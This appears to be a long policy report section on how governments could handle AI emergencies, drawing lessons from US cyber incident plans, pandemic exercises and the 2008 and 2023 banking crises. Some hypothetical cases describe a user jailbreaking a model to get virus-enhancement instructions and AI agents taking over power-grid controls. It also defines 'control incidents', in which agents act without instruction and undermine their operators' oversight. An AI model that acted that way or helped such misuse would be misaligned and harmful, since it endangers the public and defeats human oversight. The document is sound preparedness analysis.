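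Participants discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Michael was given the job of building a system through which developers would warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The force must report by 1 February 2027 if its 120 days run from Trump's announcement, or by 12 February if they run from the adoption of the charter, as Gold counts them.

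None of this puts Clayton in command during an emergency. The force mainly makes recommendations, and as intelligence director he cannot order the Commerce Department to lift a control or CISA to issue a directive. The force may also not last beyond the 120 days, after which Wiles can extend it or hand its work to another agency.

On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own AI task force, which National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes as the department's main link to Clayton's. The department's task force can ask prosecutors and investigators to notify it when they want to open an AI case. Such notices prevent two offices from pursuing the same company, but in an emergency they could delay the FBI unless somebody waives them.

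### Britain's lead departments

In Britain, the department that handles a subject in normal times usually leads in an emergency. If the emergency is too large for one department, ministers and officials meet in COBR, a crisis committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. The prime minister or the lead department's minister usually chairs it. COBR has no legal powers of its own, so ministers agree on decisions there and carry them out using their departments' powers.

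Several departments could lead the response to an AI emergency. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology oversees UK AISI and knows the most about AI models. The Home Office leads on terrorism and the health department on epidemics, while the National Cyber Security Centre handles the technical side of cyber attacks. If it is unclear who should lead, the Cabinet Office can decide, but it needs to know what kind of harm to expect.

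The WannaCry attack of May 2017, which locked computers across the National Health Service, shows that this system can bring ministers together quickly and still leave hospitals unsure whose instructions to follow. COBR met the next day, chaired by the Home Secretary. Government auditors later found that the health service had never rehearsed for a national cyber attack, and that it was not clear at first who should lead its response.

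### How the American cyber plan works

President Barack Obama set out the American procedure for responding to cyber incidents in Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41) in July 2016. The directive covers any "cyber incident", which it defines as an event on or through a computer network that harms, or is about to harm, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers, the information on them or the infrastructure they control. An exploitable software flaw may also count.

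Agencies then rate the incident on a common scale.

| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Unconfirmed or trivial |
| 1 | Low | Unlikely to affect public safety, national security, the economy or public confidence |
| 2 | Medium | May affect them |
| 3 | High | Likely to have a demonstrable effect on them |
| 4 | Severe | Likely to have a significant effect on them |
| 5 | Emergency | Imminent threat to large-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or American lives |

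An incident at Level 3 or above is "significant", and agencies can form a Unified Coordination Group to manage it. The NSC's committees can order one, but two agencies can also ask for one, which matters when the NSC is weak. In the group, senior staff from each agency share information and agree on priorities. The group gives nobody new powers, and every agency keeps control of its own people.

The directive divides the work into four "lines of effort". The Justice Department, mainly through the FBI, leads the threat response, which means finding and stopping the attackers. The Department of Homeland Security, through what is now CISA, leads the asset response, which means helping victims and protecting others who might be next. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. The victim manages its own recovery. If the victim is a private company, the government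 offers help but does not take over.

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan of December 2016 turns the directive into practical guidance. In December 2024, CISA published a draft revision for comment, with clearer decision points for detecting and responding to an incident and more about companies' role. The revision was still unfinished in 2025, so anyone who wanted to add AI to the plan would have been changing a document that CISA was already rewriting.

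### The plan in use: SolarWinds

In 2020 Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a SolarWinds program that many organisations use to manage their networks. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the attackers then broke into a much smaller number, including at least nine federal agencies. The security firm FireEye discovered the code while investigating a breach of its own systems and announced it on 13 December.

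CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected software that night. By 16 December, three days after the announcement, the FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office had formed a coordination group, with support from the NSA. On 5 January they said the attack was probably Russian. The government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service on 15 April, 123 days after the announcement, and the group stood down a few days later.

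The agencies started quickly because they had agreed on their roles four years earlier. But the plan did not help them notice the attack, which went undetected for about nine months. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2022 that the coordination group had given agencies a useful central forum, but that sharing information was often slow and difficult. Some agencies had also kept too few records for investigators to reconstruct what had happened.

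An AI incident would strain both of these weak points further. At a workshop in May 2026, more than 400 people from government, industry and universities discussed how well existing methods would work. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports several of their concerns. Ordinary network monitoring may miss a change in a model's behaviour. Isolating one machine may not stop an agent that has access to many services. An AI system may also behave differently when investigators run it again, so they may be unable to reproduce what went wrong.

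### The European blueprint

In June 2025, EU member states adopted a revised blueprint for managing cyber crises that connects three levels. National technical teams exchange evidence through one network, and each country's cyber crisis managers coordinate through another, EU-CyCLONe. If ministers need to decide together, they use the Council's arrangements for political crises, which the country holding the Council presidency can activate.

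EU law counts a cyber incident as large-scale if it overwhelms one member state or has a significant impact on at least two. A dangerous model in a Paris laboratory would do neither. The AI Office could pass its test results to both networks, since the Commission works with them, but the officials who received the results would be cyber specialists. The top level is the most adaptable, because ministers have used its arrangements for migration, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine.

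### Tools the United States has added for AI

CISA published an *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025, after two tabletop exercises with AI companies in 2024. It lists what companies should include when they report an attack on an AI system or a flaw in one, and describes how CISA will check the report and pass it on. Sharing is voluntary. The playbook would be useful if hackers had tampered with a company's model, but it has no instructions for a developer whose model works as intended and has become dangerous.

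Gold Eagle, the Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws that Executive Order 14409 called for, launched in July 2026. It could leave attackers fewer ways in before any incident starts.

During an incident, though, Gold Eagle and CISA could both advise the same power company on what to fix. The order has the Treasury consult CISA about the clearinghouse, but that does not settle whose advice comes first during an attack. A written rule could settle it, for example by giving CISA's priorities precedence from Level 3 upwards.

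### The Australian objection, tested on two cases

One argument in Australia's debate over a separate AI crisis plan is that if officials use a cyber plan just because a danger involves AI, the wrong agency will lead. A model could help someone make a weapon, for example, without breaching any computer system. Applying the American plan to two hypothetical cases shows how much of this argument is right.

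In the first case, AI agents on rented computers find unknown flaws in the control software of four power companies. On Monday one company notices unexplained logins, and the incident is rated Level 1 or 2. On Tuesday investigators find that the agents can operate switches at all four companies. Because the scale is based on likely consequences, the incident rises to Level 3 or 4 before anyone has lost power, and agencies can then form a coordination group. If the agents are about to black out a whole region, the incident reaches Level 5.

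In the second, a developer reports that a user has got past a model's safeguards and obtained workable instructions for making a virus more contagious. The user has already ordered some of the DNA. The likely consequences make this Level 4, or Level 5 if the virus is nearly ready. But it may not be a cyber incident under the directive's definition, because every computer involved has worked normally. A lawyer could argue that the jailbreak was a flaw in the developer's security controls, but that argument would fail if the user had downloaded an open-weight model with no safeguards.

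| Task | Lead in the power-grid case | Lead in the virus case |
|---|---|---|
| Find and stop those responsible | FBI | FBI |
| Protect possible victims | CISA, with the Energy Department | Health department; CISA has little to repair |
| Supply intelligence | Director of National Intelligence | Director of National Intelligence |
| Recover from the attack | The power companies | No breached organisation |
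| Restrict or switch off the model | Nobody named | Nobody named |

The objection holds for the definition and for who should protect the public, but not for the investigation, because the FBI would pursue the suspect in both cases. It also leaves out a gap that exists even in the power-grid case. The quickest remedy there might be for the developer to suspend an account or shut down the model. The FBI could ask for this as part of its investigation, but PPD-41 makes no agency responsible for deciding whether to shut down a model that thousands of other customers are using.

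Most of the AI incidents of 2026 would fit a cyber plan reasonably well, since agents broke into computer systems or looked for ways in. The visa applications are an exception, because Anthropic's model used a public form and the State Department said its systems were never compromised. Under PPD-41, that was arguably not a cyber incident.

Federal agencies have since defined a "control incident" in a way that would cover it. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents go wrong in training or testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas it may be the target of an ordinary cyber incident. The definition covers agents that take significant actions without instruction, in ways that undermine their operator's rules or oversight. It would not cover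 the virus case, because the model did what a user told it to do.

### An annex or a new structure?

The usual reply to the Australian argument is that a government can add an AI annex to an existing plan much faster than build something new. The agencies already have duty officers, secure rooms and legal advice, and they have worked together before. The response to SolarWinds supports this, since the coordination group was running within three days. The Super Intelligence Force, by contrast, first met 11 days after Trump announced it and then began to design a reporting system.

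Writing an annex can still be slow. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to include AI in existing incident response, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes the October practices as progress on that instruction. The practices took 15 months and are not binding. NIST also plans to update its main guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering one part for cyber incidents involving AI and a possible second part for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The second part would answer much of the Australian objection, but it is less certain than the first.

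A president could move faster by amending PPD-41, which needs only a signature. The severity scale could stay as it is, because its levels describe harm to people and institutions, with or without a breach. The definition of an incident would have to change to include dangerous abilities that government testers have confirmed. The amendment would also need to add a fifth line of effort for restricting the model. The Commerce Department is a plausible lead because it has CAISI to test the model and can use export controls, one of its few legal tools. However, the dispute over Fable 5 would make some developers wary of the department.

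Whichever department handles the likely harm should be responsible for protecting the public, which means CISA for hacking and the health department for a virus. At first officials may not know which harm to expect. A developer might report only that its model has become much better at science, or that copies of it are running somewhere outside the company. The annex should therefore name one office to lead until the danger is clearer, and set a deadline for handing over to the responsible department. The National Cyber Director could lead during a suspected cyber attack but would be a strange choice for a suspected pathogen. That is a reason to give the temporary lead to the NSC, despite its small part in 2026.

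If CISA attached the AI annex to the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, mostly cyber specialists would train for it, and they would tend to call the contacts they already had. The Federal Emergency Management Agency also runs general disaster plans for the United States, with annexes for biological and nuclear incidents. An AI annex there could use the cyber procedure for hacking and the biological one for a virus, and health officials would take part in exercises from the start.

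## What does pandemic planning teach?

Britain and the United States spent years writing and rehearsing pandemic plans before COVID-19. In 2019 an international index ranked them the two best-prepared countries, and both then suffered heavy losses. Investigators have since examined the plans, exercises and early decisions in detail, so pandemics provide better evidence than most emergencies of what a written plan achieves when people need it.

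### The American playbook

After the Ebola outbreak of 2014–15, White House staff wrote the National Security Council's *Playbook for early response to high-consequence emerging infectious disease threats* (2016). It divides an outbreak into stages and lists the questions to answer, agencies to consult and decisions to make at each one. A cluster of cases of a new pathogen abroad counts as an "elevated threat", and officials are supposed to choose between monitoring, investigating further and offering technical help. One case imported into the United States is enough for a "credible threat". At that stage, officials are supposed to prepare options for a worsening outbreak and decide early whether to ask Congress for money.

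The playbook applied to COVID-19, since it lists new coronaviruses among the pathogens of greatest concern. The outbreak in Wuhan met its criteria for an elevated threat at the end of December 2019 and for a credible threat by 21 January 2020, when officials announced the first American case. The White House asked Congress for emergency funds on 24 February, 34 days later. Axios' *Road not taken* (2020), published in late March, calculates that the government should have started gathering masks and gloves at least two months earlier.

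Trump's staff were briefed on the playbook in 2017, and the homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert, was enthusiastic about it. In 2018 John Bolton, then national security adviser, forced Bossert out and disbanded the directorate that kept the playbook, according to The Week's *The White House ignored a literal 'pandemic playbook'*. Bolton's defenders say a merged office continued the directorate's work. A former official who served under both Obama and Trump said the playbook "was thrown onto a shelf" and wondered how many agency leaders had heard of it. Mediaite's *Trump WH Reportedly Ignored Obama-Era NSC ‘Playbook’ for Pandemic Response* reports that the White House said newer plans had replaced it.

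It is hard to say how much difference the playbook would have made. For outbreaks abroad, it assigns most questions to several departments at once and many decisions to committees of the National Security Council, so it works only if somebody convenes those committees and their members want to act. It would probably have brought questions of money and supplies to senior officials in January, but it could not have made them decide well.

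### Crimson Contagion

In August 2019 the US health department ran a four-day exercise in which a new strain of bird flu spread between people around the world. The National Security Council, 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals took part. HuffPost, citing the New York Times, reported that officials in the scenario expected 110 million Americans to fall ill.

The Department of Health and Human Services' *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) says the department was supposed to lead the response but had no mechanism for assigning tasks to other departments. It would have needed more than $10 billion in new funding immediately, and it probably could not have used the main disaster fund, because the Stafford Act does not define an influenza pandemic as a major disaster. American factories could not make enough vaccines, masks or needles.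 The health department and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) each sent briefings to the White House, and participants could not tell which were official.

Much of this actually happened seven months later. In March 2020 the administration moved the lead from the health department to FEMA, while hospitals searched for protective equipment. The disaster fund problem was easier to solve than the exercise had suggested. Trump declared an emergency under the Stafford Act on 13 March and later approved major disaster declarations for every state.

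HuffPost also reports the accusation that the administration did little about the lessons. It had very little time, since the memorandum introducing the findings is dated 9 December 2019, about three weeks before the first reports from Wuhan. But the findings included a warning that slow purchasing would let other countries buy up scarce supplies, and officials could still have acted on that warning in January.

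### Exercise Cygnus

Britain had held its own rehearsal in October 2016, when more than 950 people spent three days responding to a simulated influenza pandemic that could infect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. Ministers attended simulated COBR meetings. Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the official report on the exercise, concludes that the country's plans, policies and capability were "not sufficient" for a severe pandemic.

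Nobody had an overview of the plans. Some referred to organisations that no longer existed, and some procedures existed only in the memories of staff who had worked on the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted that social care could take them. Local groups also relied on a few specialists, for example to manage large numbers of deaths. Only eight of the country's local resilience forums took part, so in a real pandemic the same specialists would have had many more groups to advise.

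Public Health England had recommended preparing legal changes in advance, and officials drafted a pandemic influenza bill. That draft became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020, as a minister told MPs (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 20th October 2020*, 2020). Parliament passed the Act within a week of receiving it. A draft bill on pausing a dangerous AI model could be kept ready just as easily.

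However, the exercise began in week seven of the pandemic, with the virus already widespread, so nobody rehearsed the first six weeks, when stopping the outbreak might still have been possible. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* (2020), the designers did not intend the exercise to cover other diseases or to identify ways of preventing widespread transmission.

The government said in 2020 that it had accepted and acted on all 22 recommendations. The *Module 1 report* (2024) of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which was chaired by Baroness Heather Hallett and could compel witnesses and documents, was more critical. The board responsible for pandemic flu readiness did not meet for a year from November 2018. The association that represents English and Welsh councils did not see the report on Cygnus until 2020, after another organisation had gone to court for it. Hallett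 concludes that exercise reports had become "an end in themselves". She recommends a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with outside experts challenging the design. Britain held a large pandemic exercise, Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025.

### The wrong pandemic

Hallett's best-known finding is that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Its only pandemic strategy, from 2011, dealt with influenza, and ministers virtually abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived. Meyer's *Federal Pandemic Response Plans*, a background paper for an exercise called Clade X, found that the vast majority of US federal plans had also covered influenza alone.

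Planning for flu did less damage than the assumption that it would spread whatever the government did. Because of that assumption, planners prepared to treat the sick and bury the dead, and put little into stopping transmission. Public Health England had built its testing and contact tracing for a few hundred cases. The health department had begun to study how East Asian countries ran quarantines, then paused the work to save staff time. A programme to give major ports emergency plans and quarantine facilities was approved in November 2019 and was unfinished when the virus arrived. South Korea, which had an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in 2015, could contain far more cases. Sir Christopher Wormald, the health department's most senior official at the time, told the Inquiry that this was "the key difference".

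Some of this is hindsight. Influenza had caused four pandemics since 1918 and was at the top of the government's risk register, so it was sensible to plan for it first. But mass testing, isolation and border checks help against many diseases, and a government can build them without guessing which one comes next. Mengesha and colleagues apply the same idea to AI in their capability-based planning. A government would repeat the flu mistake if it planned only for hacking because hacking caused most of the alarms of 2026.

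### The lost month

The Inquiry's second report examines the decisions made and judges them "too little, too late". Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) says the report calls February 2020 "a lost month", in which Prime Minister Boris Johnson chaired no COBR meetings and government work slowed during a school holiday. Having plans made this worse. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) says that misleading assurances from the health department and a general belief that Britain was well prepared contributed to the failure to see how urgent the threat was.

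The government advised people to keep apart on 16 March and imposed a lockdown on the 23rd. The Inquiry cites a modelling estimate that a lockdown one week earlier would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July, though this depends on how people would have behaved. The Inquiry also thinks the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the milder restrictions had come sooner.

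A week mattered so much because the virus was spreading so fast. If infections double every three and a half days, which is close to the British rate that March, a week's delay multiplies them by four. Steady AI progress adds only about 4% in a week, even at a four-month doubling time, so urgency in AI has to come from a particular event, such as the theft of a model's weights.

None of the UK's four governments had a strategy for leaving the lockdown when they entered it. American officials made the same mistake on a small scale with Fable 5.

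### Did better-prepared countries do better?

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave 195 countries a score out of 100 for their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The average was 40.2.

Early studies found no sign that countries with higher scores fared better. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) compared the scores with reported deaths per million up to 1 July 2020 and found a weak positive correlation (r = 0.31), meaning that higher-scoring countries reported somewhat more deaths. In a regression that included the share of people aged 65 and over, that share predicted deaths but the index did not. Abbey and colleagues (2020) also found that the index failed to predict how well countries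 coped, though they looked only at members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

These comparisons were unfair to rich countries, which tend to have older populations and to record deaths more completely. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) tried to correct for both. They used estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) instead of reported deaths, and divided each country's figure by the number expected from its age structure. They then compared the resulting ratios with the index, controlling for income. After these adjustments, higher scores were associated with lower mortality (a coefficient of −0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.35 to −0.08).

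That reverses the early result, but the new finding is fragile. It did not hold when the researchers used excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) or *The Economist*, and several of the researchers worked for organisations behind the index. Bollyky and colleagues (2022) had also adjusted for age, across 177 countries and territories, and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. They did find fewer infections where people trusted their government and each other.

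The capacities in the index probably help somewhat, but a country's rank is a poor guide to how it will do. An index can count laboratories, laws and written plans, but it is much worse at measuring whether a president will use them. A score for AI readiness based on counting institutes and strategies would have the same weakness.

### The World Health Organization's alarm

The WHO can declare a "public health emergency of international concern", which the International Health Regulations define as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the international spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. To decide what to report, governments ask four questions: whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it is likely to spread across borders, and whether it is likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the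 answer to any two is yes, they must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. The WHO's director-general then decides whether to declare an emergency, after hearing from a committee of experts.

The World Health Organization's emergency committee on the new coronavirus met on 22 and 23 January 2020, and its members were divided. Several thought it was too early to declare an emergency, partly because the alert system was "binary", with no intermediate level. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare one. He reconvened the committee on 30 January, when there were 98 confirmed cases in 18 countries outside China, and declared an emergency that day.

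The week of hesitation was unfortunate, but the inaction after the WHO declared its highest level of alert matters more. Britain's lost month began two days after that declaration. Governments could ignore the recommendations that came with it, and few had tied any domestic action to the declaration. An international alert for AI would do little unless national plans included specific steps to take in response.

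In June 2024, member states amended the regulations to add a second, higher level, the "pandemic emergency". It applies to a communicable disease that is spreading widely or is likely to, threatens to overwhelm health systems and cause serious disruption, and requires action by whole governments. The amendments took effect in September 2025, although the United States had rejected them. A higher level would not have helped the committee on 23 January, which lacked a lower one like the Watch level suggested for AI.

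### What had been built beforehand

Vaccines were the great success of the Covid-19 response, mostly because of work done before the virus appeared. Researchers had spent years developing messenger RNA technology, which allows the same manufacturing process to be used for different vaccines. From earlier work on MERS, they also knew how to stabilise the spike protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna gave its vaccine to a first volunteer 65 days later. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, 326 days after the sequence was published. Earlier vaccines had usually taken years.

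Governments shortened the wait for vaccines by buying them before they knew which would work. In July 2020 the United States agreed to pay $1.95 billion for the first 100 million doses of Pfizer's vaccine if regulators authorised it. It also paid other companies to start manufacturing while trials were running. Some of that money was bound to go on vaccines that failed or came late, but that loss was far smaller than the cost of another month of pandemic. A year earlier, the Crimson Contagion exercise had identified the need for such money but not a source for it.

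In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. Developers would prepare prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses, and regulators would agree trial designs in advance. Barnsley and colleagues (2024) estimated that vaccines within 100 days could have averted another 8.3 million deaths from COVID-19, assuming that manufacturing also kept pace.

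The closest AI equivalents are general defences that can be adapted quickly to a new threat. They include test suites prepared before a model arrives, agreements that give defenders early access, and paid contracts with firms that would repair hospital software in an emergency. A hundred-day target would be too slow, though, because by then open-weight models may be only weeks from matching the model that prompted the alarm.

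### The pandemic office as a model for AI

Congress created the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in December 2022, and it opened the following year. Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, saw it as a template for AI policy. In *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review, he highlights its duties to look across all biological threats, clarify which agency does what, run drills and advise the president directly. He also points out that the American approach at the time put a lot of effort into testing models and almost none into deciding what to do if a test found something alarming.

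In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar unit for AI that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers. They tested the government's readiness against three hypothetical cases: loss of control, stolen model weights, and a public model that helps someone build a biological weapon. In the first, a company builds a model that speeds up its research tenfold. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. A unit with a known telephone number would fix that part of the problem at almost no cost.

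President Biden appointed a retired general, Paul Friedrichs, to run the office. By mid-2025 the second Trump administration had left it largely without staff, and Gerald Parker, the White House biosecurity official expected to oversee it, resigned that July. Bolton had been able to disband the earlier directorate because it existed only by the president's choice. Congress established the new office in law to prevent a repeat, but a law cannot easily make a president hire people or listen to them.

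An AI office in the White House would face the same risk at every change of government, and perhaps sooner if it annoyed the industry. Placing the duty officers and testers in a department with career staff would make them harder to remove but put them further from the president. Congress could also require the office to hold a yearly exercise and report the results, so that any decline would at least be visible.

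### Where the comparison breaks down

Once a virus is spreading, laboratories in many countries can take samples, and after the COVID-19 virus's genetic sequence was published on 11 January 2020, anyone with the right equipment could design a test from it. A new frontier model may exist only on one company's computers, so the first weeks of assessment depend on that company's cooperation. Wasil adds that scientists understand pathogens much better than the inner workings of AI models, and that the threats from AI are more varied.

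Pandemic planners can also use a long record of outbreaks to estimate roughly how often pandemics occur and how many people they kill. Nobody has such figures for leaps in AI capability. But the history of influenza also led British and American planners to concentrate on the wrong disease. With less history to draw on, AI planners have less excuse for assuming that the next event will resemble the last.

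AI should be easier to contain than a virus in one respect. To slow a virus, governments had to restrict tens of millions of people who had done nothing wrong. With an unreleased model, an order to one company could end the danger in an afternoon, if the law allowed it and no one outside the company had the weights. Pandemic plans are mostly about coping with spread, but an AI plan can put much more effort into the short period before spread begins, which is the stage that Cygnus skipped. After a theft or an open release, the problem becomes much more like a virus because copies multiply.

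The other large difference is that people want the AI. Unlike a virus, it earns companies revenue and helps hospitals do their work. A model that can find flaws in power-grid software can also help engineers repair them. Health officials had to weigh the harm of the disease against the harm of the lockdown. Officials dealing with AI also have to consider the value of the model itself, and a wealthy company will regularly make a good case to them for that value.

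## What does financial-crisis planning teach?

Banks resemble AI developers more closely than viruses do. They are private companies that many people rely on, they can get into trouble within hours, and regulators watch them while they are healthy. The 2008 financial crisis is also a rare case in which officials had written an emergency plan a few months before they needed it.

### "Break the Glass"

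Henry Paulson became US Treasury Secretary in 2006 and told his staff to prepare for a financial shock. The work became urgent in March 2008, when the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed and the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, financed its sale to J.P. Morgan. Two Treasury officials, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, then drafted a plan for a wider collapse, called "Break the Glass" after a fire alarm behind glass. In April they and Paulson took it to the Federal Reserve's chair, Ben Bernanke, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*.

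Banks had lost money on mortgage securities and were running short of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Swagel (2009) recalls in *The Financial Crisis* that the memorandum went through more than a dozen versions. It outlined a $500 billion fund and four options for using it.

| Option in the memorandum | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Buy the troubled assets | Centre of the request to Congress in September 2008; Paulson dropped it on 12 November |
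| Insure the assets against losses | The Treasury and the Fed later did this for Citigroup and Bank of America |
| Buy stakes in banks | Main programme from 13 October |
| Refinance risky mortgages with a government guarantee | Nothing on a large scale before the change of government in January 2009 |

All four needed new legislation, and Paulson did not ask for it. The economy was still growing in April, so his staff saw no chance that Congress would agree. *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (Jester, Nason and Norton 2018), a draft account by three other Treasury insiders, adds that a refusal might have set off the collapse the staff feared. Congress would act only when Paulson and Bernanke could say that the crisis had arrived, and by then it might be too late.

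The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September. Investors rushed to withdraw from money market funds, and large companies told the Treasury that they might not be able to pay their staff. On 20 September the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal for a $700 billion fund to buy mortgage-related assets. One clause would have barred the courts from reviewing the Secretary's decisions. The House of Representatives rejected an amended bill on 29 September, and share prices fell by almost 9% that day. On 3 October Congress passed a longer version, which created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) and included several layers of oversight.

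Within days the Treasury decided to buy shares in banks instead of their mortgage-backed securities. Banks held more than 20,000 different securities of this kind, and advisers expected even small test auctions to take until December. Buying shares was simpler, and each dollar of new capital could support $8 to $12 of lending. The law allowed this because it defined troubled assets to include any financial instrument that the Secretary, after consulting the Fed's chair, judged necessary to buy for financial stability.

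Staff wrote most of the terms in four days. On 13 October, 28 days after Lehman's bankruptcy, the heads of the nine largest banks agreed to take the money. The Treasury had no power to compel them, so it made the terms attractive. Swagel advises that academics who want the government to "force" banks to do something should cite the section of the law that allows it. Many proposals for AI emergencies would also be better if they cited the legal authority for the actions they recommend.

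The memorandum gave officials a list of options when they needed one, but it did not give them legal authority or finished contracts. Having several options mattered because the one Paulson preferred proved too slow. Similarly, an AI plan that covered only pausing a model would be inadequate if someone had already stolen the weights.

Congress had approved a fund to buy assets, but the law was worded broadly enough that the Treasury could buy shares in banks instead. The switch hurt the Treasury politically, and by early November officials doubted that Congress would release the second half of the money. Swagel insists that Paulson had sincerely meant to buy assets, and that Congress would never have passed a bill to buy stakes in banks. An AI emergency law may need the same flexibility, but officials would keep more trust if they named the possible measures when they asked Congress for it.

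### Tools that save time

Emergency lending is the oldest of the four main tools. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, added in 1932, lets the Fed lend beyond ordinary banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The Fed used it for Bear Stearns and the insurer AIG. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act narrowed the power. The Fed now needs the Treasury Secretary's approval and must open its loans to a broad group of firms instead of rescuing one. It still does not need a vote in Congress, which took 13 days to pass TARP.

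The Dodd-Frank Act also requires the largest banks to write resolution plans, or "living wills", that explain how they could fail without wrecking the financial system. In a crisis, regulators would already know which services have to continue and which parts of the bank they could sell. Regulators can reject a weak plan, and in 2016 they rejected those of five large American banks. No American bank of that size has yet had to follow its plan. When Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan for it but arranged a takeover by UBS instead.

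In a stress test, regulators imagine a severe recession, estimate each bank's losses and check whether it would have enough capital left. The U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Plan* (2009) introduced the first one to find out which large banks could keep lending through a deep downturn. Regular tests identify weak banks while they can still raise money from investors.

The law also assigns roles in advance. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and takes over failed banks, normally using the method that costs its fund the least. If that method would endanger the whole financial system, the boards of the FDIC and the Fed can recommend an exception, and the Treasury Secretary decides after consulting the president.

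### The Silicon Valley Bank weekend

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies, which kept far more in their accounts than the FDIC insured. The bank had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on Thursday, and the bank failed on Friday, according to testimony to Congress by the Fed's vice chair for supervision (Barr 2023, *Bank Oversight*).

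By Sunday the Treasury Secretary had approved exceptions for SVB and for Signature Bank, which had also failed, so the FDIC could guarantee all their deposits. The Fed also created a lending programme that accepted government bonds at face value. A bank with a $100 bond that would sell for $85 could borrow $100 against it instead of taking the kind of loss that had started the run on SVB.

The response came about three days after the run began, compared with 28 days in 2008, mainly because officials already had the powers and knew who had to approve what. The measures calmed most depositors, though another large bank, First Republic, failed on 1 May.

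A standing facility helps only firms that are ready to use it. The Fed's ordinary lending service for banks was open to Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) throughout, but a bank has to pledge assets before it can borrow. Fed staff worked with SVB from Thursday afternoon until the next morning to pledge as much as possible, according to Claims Journal's *Many to Blame for Silicon Valley Bank Failure, Fed Official Tells Congress* (2023), but it was not enough.

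Supervisors had noticed many of SVB's problems, and the Federal Reserve had 31 supervisory findings open at the bank at the end of 2022. In mid-February 2023, staff warned the Fed's board about SVB's exposure to interest rates, but nobody grasped how quickly its customers could withdraw their money. The Fed's own review (Federal Reserve, 2023) concludes that supervisors underestimated the danger as the bank grew, then did too little to make it fix the problems they found.

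The review also blames looser rules and a change in supervisory policy. The law firm Davis Polk's *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023) argues that the Fed's inspector general blamed supervisory staff more and the rules less. Either way, a regulator that reports problems without setting firm deadlines may see few of them fixed.

How strictly the Federal Reserve supervised a bank depended partly on the bank's size. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) passed $100 billion in assets in 2021, but because of transition periods, its first stress test would not have come until 2024. Even an earlier test might have missed the problem, because the Fed's main scenarios in those years combined a recession with falling interest rates, and SVB failed after rates had risen. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision at the time, acknowledged that size is not always a good proxy for risk. The same is true of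 training computation, which some AI laws use to decide which models to regulate.

### The exercises before Northern Rock

From 2004, three years before they needed a plan for a failing bank, the British Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority rehearsed several kinds of financial crisis. According to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), the first exercises revealed that nobody had worked out how to handle a large insolvent bank, or who would do it. In 2005 the three bodies concluded that the law allowed them only to either let such a bank fail or bail it out.

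The economy was doing well, so the Treasury prioritized other work. After two more exercises, in December 2006 and March 2007, the three bodies agreed to prepare a consultation paper on new powers. They had not yet published it when Northern Rock, a large mortgage lender, ran short of cash.

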